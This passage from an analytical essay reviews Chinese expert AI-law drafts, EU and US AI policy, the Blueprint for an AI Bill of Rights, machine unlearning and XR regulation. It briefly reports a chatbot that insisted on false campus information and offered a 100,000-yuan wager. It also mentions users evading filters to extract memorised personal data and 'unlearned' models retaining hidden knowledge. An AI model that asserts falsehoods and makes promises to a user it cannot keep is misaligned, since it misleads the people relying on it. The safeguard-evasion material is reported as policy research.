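She considers MAIL's whistleblower clause broader than the EU AI Act's because it covers reports of general safety and legal concerns, while the EU law covers breaches of the Act itself. She finds that Western legislation on AI agents, which are systems that act for a user with some independence, has barely begun. In March 2026, CUPL scholars made agents' limits and authorisation their first research priority.

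Her summary of CUPL's liability rules leaves out two conditions that appear in the English translation of the 2024 text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). A foundation-model provider that knew of misuse is liable only if it also failed to take the necessary measures. CUPL, like MAIL, also makes some providers disprove fault, though only for "critical AI", which includes systems with a significant effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size. The two drafts are therefore more similar than her comparison suggests.

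### Who pays when a chatbot gives bad advice

In an invented case, a laboratory trains a closed foundation model, a general model on which other companies build products. One company turns it into a chatbot that recommends drug doses, but skips the safety assessment required by law. A clinic follows the chatbot's advice and a patient loses 100,000 yuan. The laboratory had ignored complaints about the chatbot.

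Under CUPL's draft, the chatbot probably counts as critical AI, so the company pays unless it can prove that it was not at fault, which will be hard without the assessment. The laboratory knew about the problem and did nothing, so it is jointly liable, and the patient can collect the full 100,000 yuan from either the company or the laboratory. The clinic may owe money too, since the draft allows doctors to use AI decisions only as a reference. If the laboratory's model had been open source, the laboratory would not be jointly liable.

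MAIL also requires the company to disprove fault. The laboratory's liability depends more on its own work, such as whether it tested the model properly, than on what it knew about the company. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues also describe a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI in some circumstances. This might reduce what the company or the laboratory owes, but Hine does not mention it in her short comparison.

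Under Nanjing's draft, a court would divide the damages. If it assigned 60% to the company, 30% to the laboratory and 10% to the clinic, they would owe 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 yuan. The difference from CUPL's draft matters most if the company goes bankrupt. The patient can still recover everything from the laboratory under CUPL's draft, but could lose 60,000 yuan under Nanjing's unless another rule makes the parties jointly liable.

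CUPL's open-source exemption could have large effects in China, where companies such as DeepSeek release models whose weights anyone can download. The draft does not define "open source", so it is unclear whether publishing the weights would be enough to qualify.

For now, courts decide such cases under general civil law. In a case described by Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), a legal newspaper, a chatbot gave a user named Liang false information about a university campus. It insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When Liang showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a binding promise for itself or its provider.

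### Do expert drafts become law?

Hine says nobody knows whether any of the three drafts will become official regulation. She cites the Personal Information Protection Law as a precedent. Zhang Xinbao, a professor at Renmin University, led an expert draft in 2019 and took part in the legislative process until the law's adoption in 2021. Hine finds some similarity between the draft and the law.

The same law also provides a counterexample. According to DigiChina, a government office asked a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to work on personal data, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and by the time it resumed, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft is visible in the final text.

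Timing seems to explain the difference. Zhang Xinbao's team wrote two years before the law passed, and the earlier team 16 years before. The government announced in May 2023 that it would work on an AI law, and the first version of MAIL came out that August. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that conditions for a unified law were "not ripe". The National Development and Reform Commission then promised faster work in July, according to Merits & Tree, and again on 3 November. The November statement makes Hine's precedent more relevant than when she wrote, but the government has been promising this law for three and a half years.

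If China does pass the law, it may look most like Nanjing's draft. The commission plans a general law alongside narrower rules, and Chen Kun, the Nanjing draft's lead author, had already argued for a basic law with separate statutes. But the two plans are similar only in structure, and the commission also called its law "comprehensive", which could equally describe the other two drafts.

Hine also makes a more modest prediction, that the drafts will probably shape narrower regulations even without a general law. This is plausible but hard to verify. CUPL's 2024 draft required both visible and invisible labels on AI content, and so did the government's labelling measures a year later. But the deep synthesis provisions had already combined technical marks with conspicuous labels, so the scholars may have been following the regulators. One of CUPL's drafters, Cheng Ying, works at a research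 institute attached to the industry ministry, so scholars and regulators can easily influence each other.

AI agents would be a better test of MAIL's influence, because the official rules for them are still at an early stage. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines on agents, and the standards committee TC260 has proposed eight new standards for them. If those standards adopt MAIL's combination of withdrawing authorisation, stopping the agent and requiring users to exercise reasonable control, that would be some evidence of influence.

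### From text to enforcement

A legal text does not show how often officials apply it, or against whom. Sheehan rejects the common objection that Chinese regulations are meaningless because Xi and the Party can ignore them whenever they like, and companies' behaviour supports him. Eleven companies had reportedly completed filings and received approval for their generative AI services within three weeks of the Interim Measures taking effect. After the rules on AI companions, some major platforms suspended their role-play features pending review, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

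Other provisions have had less effect. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer writing in DigiChina's 2023 forum, knew of no enforcement of the personal information law's safeguards on automated decisions. In the same forum, Mingli Shi noted that several agencies still shared responsibility for privacy, even though the law had authorised the CAC to coordinate them. She warned that the national AI office proposed in MAIL would have the same trouble unless it had real powers to investigate and enforce. So even if Zhang Xinbao's draft shaped the law, its protections may not have reached the public.

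The CAC publishes some enforcement figures. Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. To judge Hine and Floridi's warning about online freedom, a researcher would need to know how many of those pieces were scams and how many were satire or political criticism.

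## European and US comparisons, machine unlearning and extended reality

Hine co-authored two papers, led by Huw Roberts, that compare governments' stated aims for AI with their actions. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*, from 2021, covers the European Union and the United States, and its companion covers China and the EU. Hine also wrote a short critique with Floridi of a White House document on AI and civil rights, and led studies of machine unlearning and extended reality.

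In the 2021 paper, Roberts and colleagues compare each government's stated aims with its progress, using budgets, laws, rankings and other experts' assessments as evidence. They then apply their own ethical standards, even where a government has fully achieved its aims.

Roberts and colleagues measured governments against their own aims, a standard that governments can hardly object to. But strategies rarely say how to measure success, so the researchers had to choose the indicators.

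### The EU and the United States in 2021

In April 2018 the European Commission set three priorities for AI: strengthening industry, preparing for social and economic change, and creating an ethical and legal framework. A group of 52 experts then wrote guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. The guidelines were voluntary. In April 2021 the Commission proposed binding rules in a draft AI Act, with four levels of risk:

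- **Unacceptable:** a ban on uses such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation
- **High:** duties on data quality, documentation, oversight and security for AI that affects safety or fundamental rights
- **Limited:** a duty to be open with users about chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems
- **Minimal:** voluntary codes of conduct

American policy aimed mainly at staying ahead of other countries. Trump's 2019 executive order and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 called for more research, better training for workers and trustworthy AI. White House guidance from November 2020 told agencies to avoid overregulating the private sector.

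| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main priority | Individual citizens | National competitiveness |
| Signs of progress | €150 million pledged to AI companies, an ethics checklist, the draft AI Act | A commitment to double non-defence AI research funding, $1 billion for 12 research hubs |
| Shortfalls | Too little investment, large gaps between member states | Few federal safeguards, 9th of 25 advanced economies in readiness for automation |
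| Verdict at home | Ethically superior | Inadequate |
| Main recommendations | Protect the privacy of groups, limit environmental harm, support European technology companies | Pass enforceable rules, strengthen antitrust policy, cooperate with allies and competitors |

Most of the signs of progress are promises or spending, which show effort more than results. Roberts and colleagues also cite an index of AI readiness, in which Finland is 55 places above Croatia, as evidence that member states without AI strategies are falling behind. But the index gives credit for having a "vision", so a country with a strategy may score well partly because it has one.

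The verdict also compares American practice with a European proposal, the draft AI Act. Roberts and colleagues expected the Act to guide good behaviour and penalise the worst offenders, but their own evidence gave reasons to doubt this. Most providers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance, and in a 2019 survey more than half of small companies did not comply with the EU's existing data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Floridi, a co-author, had belonged to the expert group that wrote the EU guidelines, as a footnote discloses.

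### Meeting an aim and failing the ethical test

Facial recognition shows how a government can meet its own goals and still do badly by the paper's standards. The White House wanted to avoid burdensome rules, and federal agencies introduced very few. Officials criticised states that considered banning the technology. San Francisco stopped its own agencies from using it in 2019 and Portland banned private use, but neither city could restrict the federal government.

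Federal policy had therefore achieved its aim of light regulation. Roberts and colleagues still judge it inadequate, because biased facial recognition had led to discrimination and companies could adopt superficial ethics policies to put off real regulation. They cite the credit agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the airline industry before the Boeing 737 crashes as warnings about self-regulation.

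A defender of the American approach could reply that light regulation was only a means to innovation, so it should be judged by whether its benefits outweighed its harms. Roberts and colleagues mention experts who doubt that less regulation means more innovation, but do not weigh the benefits against the harms. Their verdict depends on treating protection from discrimination as a basic requirement that economic gains cannot override. Many people would agree, but American policy documents did not set that standard.

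The paper also predicted that the EU and the US would not cooperate deeply, even under Biden. The EU wanted more control over foreign technology companies, while the US wanted open markets for them. Both had endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, but Roberts and colleagues expected them to interpret words like "privacy" differently. In July 2020 the European Court of Justice had ruled that an agreement on transatlantic data transfers did not adequately protect Europeans' data. The prediction has held up well. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American technology companies.

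### China and the EU

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) compare what the Chinese and EU AI strategies aim to do, how each government promotes AI in the public and private sectors, and who is supposed to benefit. They find that China focuses mainly on innovation, with a more recent emphasis on "common prosperity", the Communist Party's slogan for spreading wealth more evenly. The EU focuses on ethical outcomes, which it tries to achieve by protecting fundamental rights.

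The paper first appeared online in March 2021, and the journal The Information Society published a revised version in 2022. Xi made common prosperity a priority between the two versions, in August 2021. A government's stated aims can therefore change during a study, and the evidence of progress may then relate to its earlier aims.

Measuring each government against its own aims cannot rank the two, so any ranking has to come from the ethical step. If China reached most of its innovation targets and the EU protected only some of the rights it promised to protect, China would have met its aims more fully, but its policy would not necessarily be better. In their 2023 critique of the White House document, Hine and Floridi draw on this paper for one ethical concern about China, that its personal information law permits mass surveillance in the name of national security.

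Roberts and colleagues nevertheless make recommendations to both sides and argue that each could learn from the other. This follows from their pluralism, since a government with worse safeguards may still have better ways of spreading the benefits of AI.

### The AI Act since the draft

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, addresses some of the weaknesses Roberts and colleagues had found in the draft. They had criticised it for ignoring risks to society as a whole, and the final version requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers of general-purpose models must also document how much energy their models use, which is a small response to the complaint about the environment. People can complain to a national authority, and those affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation. The maximum fine rose to €35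 million or 7% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act still includes no right to group privacy and excludes military AI. It also lets police use live facial recognition in some cases, such as a terrorist threat or a search for a missing person.

The duties on high-risk systems matter most for the 2021 verdict, because Roberts and colleagues expected them to provide a "robust enforcement mechanism". These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, which would postpone them until as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a survey of policy up to early 2026, describes tension between the Commission, which wanted simpler rules, and the European Parliament, which wanted to keep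 strong protections.

Any delay weakens the case for European superiority, which rested on protections that had not yet taken effect. The US does not look better as a result, because it has no equivalent federal law.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022 the Biden White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, after a year of public consultation. It has five principles:

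- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have protection from abusive data practices and a say in how others use their data.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and understand how it affects them.
- People should be able to opt out and deal with a human instead.

In their 2023 critique, Hine and Floridi welcomed the Blueprint as a new American idea of a Good AI Society and considered its attention to communities unique internationally. Under the Blueprint, companies should assess and repair harm to neighbourhoods and other groups as well as to individuals. They should also give explanations in plain language, which Hine and Floridi thought could be more useful than the GDPR's unclear right to "meaningful information" about automated decisions. China's rules on recommendation algorithms require an explanation only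 when a decision has a major effect on someone's rights or interests.

They also found problems in the text. It defines an automated system so broadly that almost any software could count. It calls for "fully transparent" models in areas such as criminal justice. Many machine learning systems could not meet that requirement, so a strict reading might rule out useful ones. The text allows necessary and proportionate surveillance without banning any particular use, and Hine and Floridi worried that this could let mass surveillance grow.

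But their main objection was that the Blueprint had no legal force. They expected it to have some influence on federal agencies but little on private companies unless Congress or the states passed laws. There were early signs of trouble even inside government, where the health and energy departments had each promised a related report in 2022 but had not published it by early 2023. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* also criticizes the lack of enforcement, and identifies the special treatment of law enforcement as perhaps the greatest limitation.

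The forecast was largely right. Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the Blueprint, and in March 2024 his budget office told federal agencies to test for discrimination and notify people when AI affected their rights. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and that April his budget office replaced the instructions with new ones that kept some safeguards for high-impact uses. The Blueprint was never binding, so it did not need to be repealed, and it is now an archived document of the Biden White House.

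Hine and Floridi had hoped that two stalled federal bills might turn some of its ideas into law, but both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. They also had hopes for state legislation, citing an Illinois biometric privacy law under which Facebook had agreed to pay $550 million over its use of facial recognition. The University of Turku survey lists newer Californian laws on risks from large AI developers and on digital replicas of people, along with rules that apply discrimination law to the use of AI in hiring.

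In Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, the Trump administration asserted that federal policy should override state AI laws, though it is uncertain whether the order will survive a constitutional challenge. Roberts and colleagues had warned in 2021 that Americans' protection would depend on where they lived. Federal preemption would reduce that difference, but without a similarly strong federal law, it would do so by removing the stronger state protections.

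### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Deleting a record from the training set does not remove it from a model that has memorised it. Language models sometimes reproduce email addresses and phone numbers from their training data, and users can often get around filters meant to prevent this.

The two broad approaches to machine unlearning are exact and approximate. Exact unlearning retrains part of the system. For example, a company could divide a million records into 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions. To remove one person's record, it would retrain only the model that had used it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. However, each model learns from less data and may be less accurate. Approximate unlearning changes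 the existing model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it resembles a model that was never trained on the data.

Most earlier work on the ethics of machine unlearning concerned the EU's "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some personal information deleted. In *Supporting Trustworthy AI Through Machine Unlearning*, Hine, Novelli and colleagues (2024) argue that unlearning could also support all five of the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI.

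| OECD principle | How unlearning could help | Risk or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Artists could withdraw their work after training, and companies could avoid full retraining | Some methods need a lot of computing power |
| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Companies could remove personal data and biased labels | The model may become less accurate, or infer race from postal codes |
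| Transparency and explainability | Researchers could learn which parts of a model affect which categories | This research is at an early stage |
| Robustness, security and safety | Companies could undo some attacks that corrupt training data | Attackers could make deletion requests that skew the model |
| Accountability | Companies could correct faults found after release | Companies might use data unlawfully and offer to remove it later |

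Some of these benefits are better supported than others. In one experiment, using unlearning to correct maliciously altered labels recovered nearly the original accuracy in much less time than retraining. The environmental argument is weaker. Hine and colleagues write that training one model with 213 million parameters emits over 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide. But that 2019 estimate was for an automated search through many model designs, and the researchers who made it put a single training run of a comparable model at 192 pounds. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that retraining one model produces high emissions, although retraining modern models can still do so because they are far larger.

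Their recommendations fall into six categories, beginning with accessibility. People should not have to search through confusing web pages or pay a large fee to make a request. They also want unlearning to be "certifiable", meaning that the model performs within a set threshold of one trained without the data. This is too weak as a test of deletion, because removing one phone number from a model trained on billions of words would barely change its performance. The model could pass whether or not it retained the number.

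Chuan Guo and colleagues, whose 2020 paper they cite for this idea, use a stricter test. For any set of possible models T, the following must hold:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(the unlearned model is in T) ÷ P(a model retrained without the data is in T) ≤ e^ε

If ε is 0, nobody can tell the two procedures apart by examining the resulting models. If ε is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by up to about 10%. Guo and colleagues proved such guarantees for linear models, which are much simpler than the neural networks behind chatbots.

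For large language models, later research suggests that unlearning often hides information without removing it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. BlueDot Impact's *What is machine unlearning and why is it useful?* adds that a model may reconstruct a dangerous ability from its remaining knowledge. It also describes a technique that reduced hazardous knowledge but made the model worse at virology and computer security.

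These results matter most for privacy and security, where leftover information can do harm. Suppression might be enough for an artist who only wants a company to stop imitating their style. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi argue more generally that it is unclear whether the technical methods match the ethical goals. Interest in the policy uses of unlearning has still continued. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) cites Hine's paper as early work on the subject and treats AI regulation as a newer and perhaps more compelling reason to develop unlearning than the right to be forgotten.

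### Immersive extended reality

Hine has also studied how European law applies to extended reality (XR). *Safety and Privacy in Immersive Extended Reality* (Hine, Rezende and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety and privacy harms of immersive virtual and augmented reality. It assesses how well the GDPR, product safety legislation, the ePrivacy Directive, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act address these harms, and recommends ways for EU legislators to fill the gaps. The EU was already exploring rules for this kind of technology.

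The privacy problem arises because a headset cannot work without tracking its user's movements. In 2023 Vivek Nair and colleagues showed that 100 seconds of head and hand movements were enough to identify a player from more than 55,000 others with 94% accuracy. The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection when a company uses it to identify someone, but that protection might not apply if the company used the same movements to work out what holds a player's attention. The AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, but the ban does not cover games.

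Gaps between laws can also leave users unprotected. Product safety rules cover a headset that overheats, but when one user's avatar gropes another's, the headset is working as intended. The platform's duties under the Digital Services Act then depend partly on whether national law makes the act illegal.
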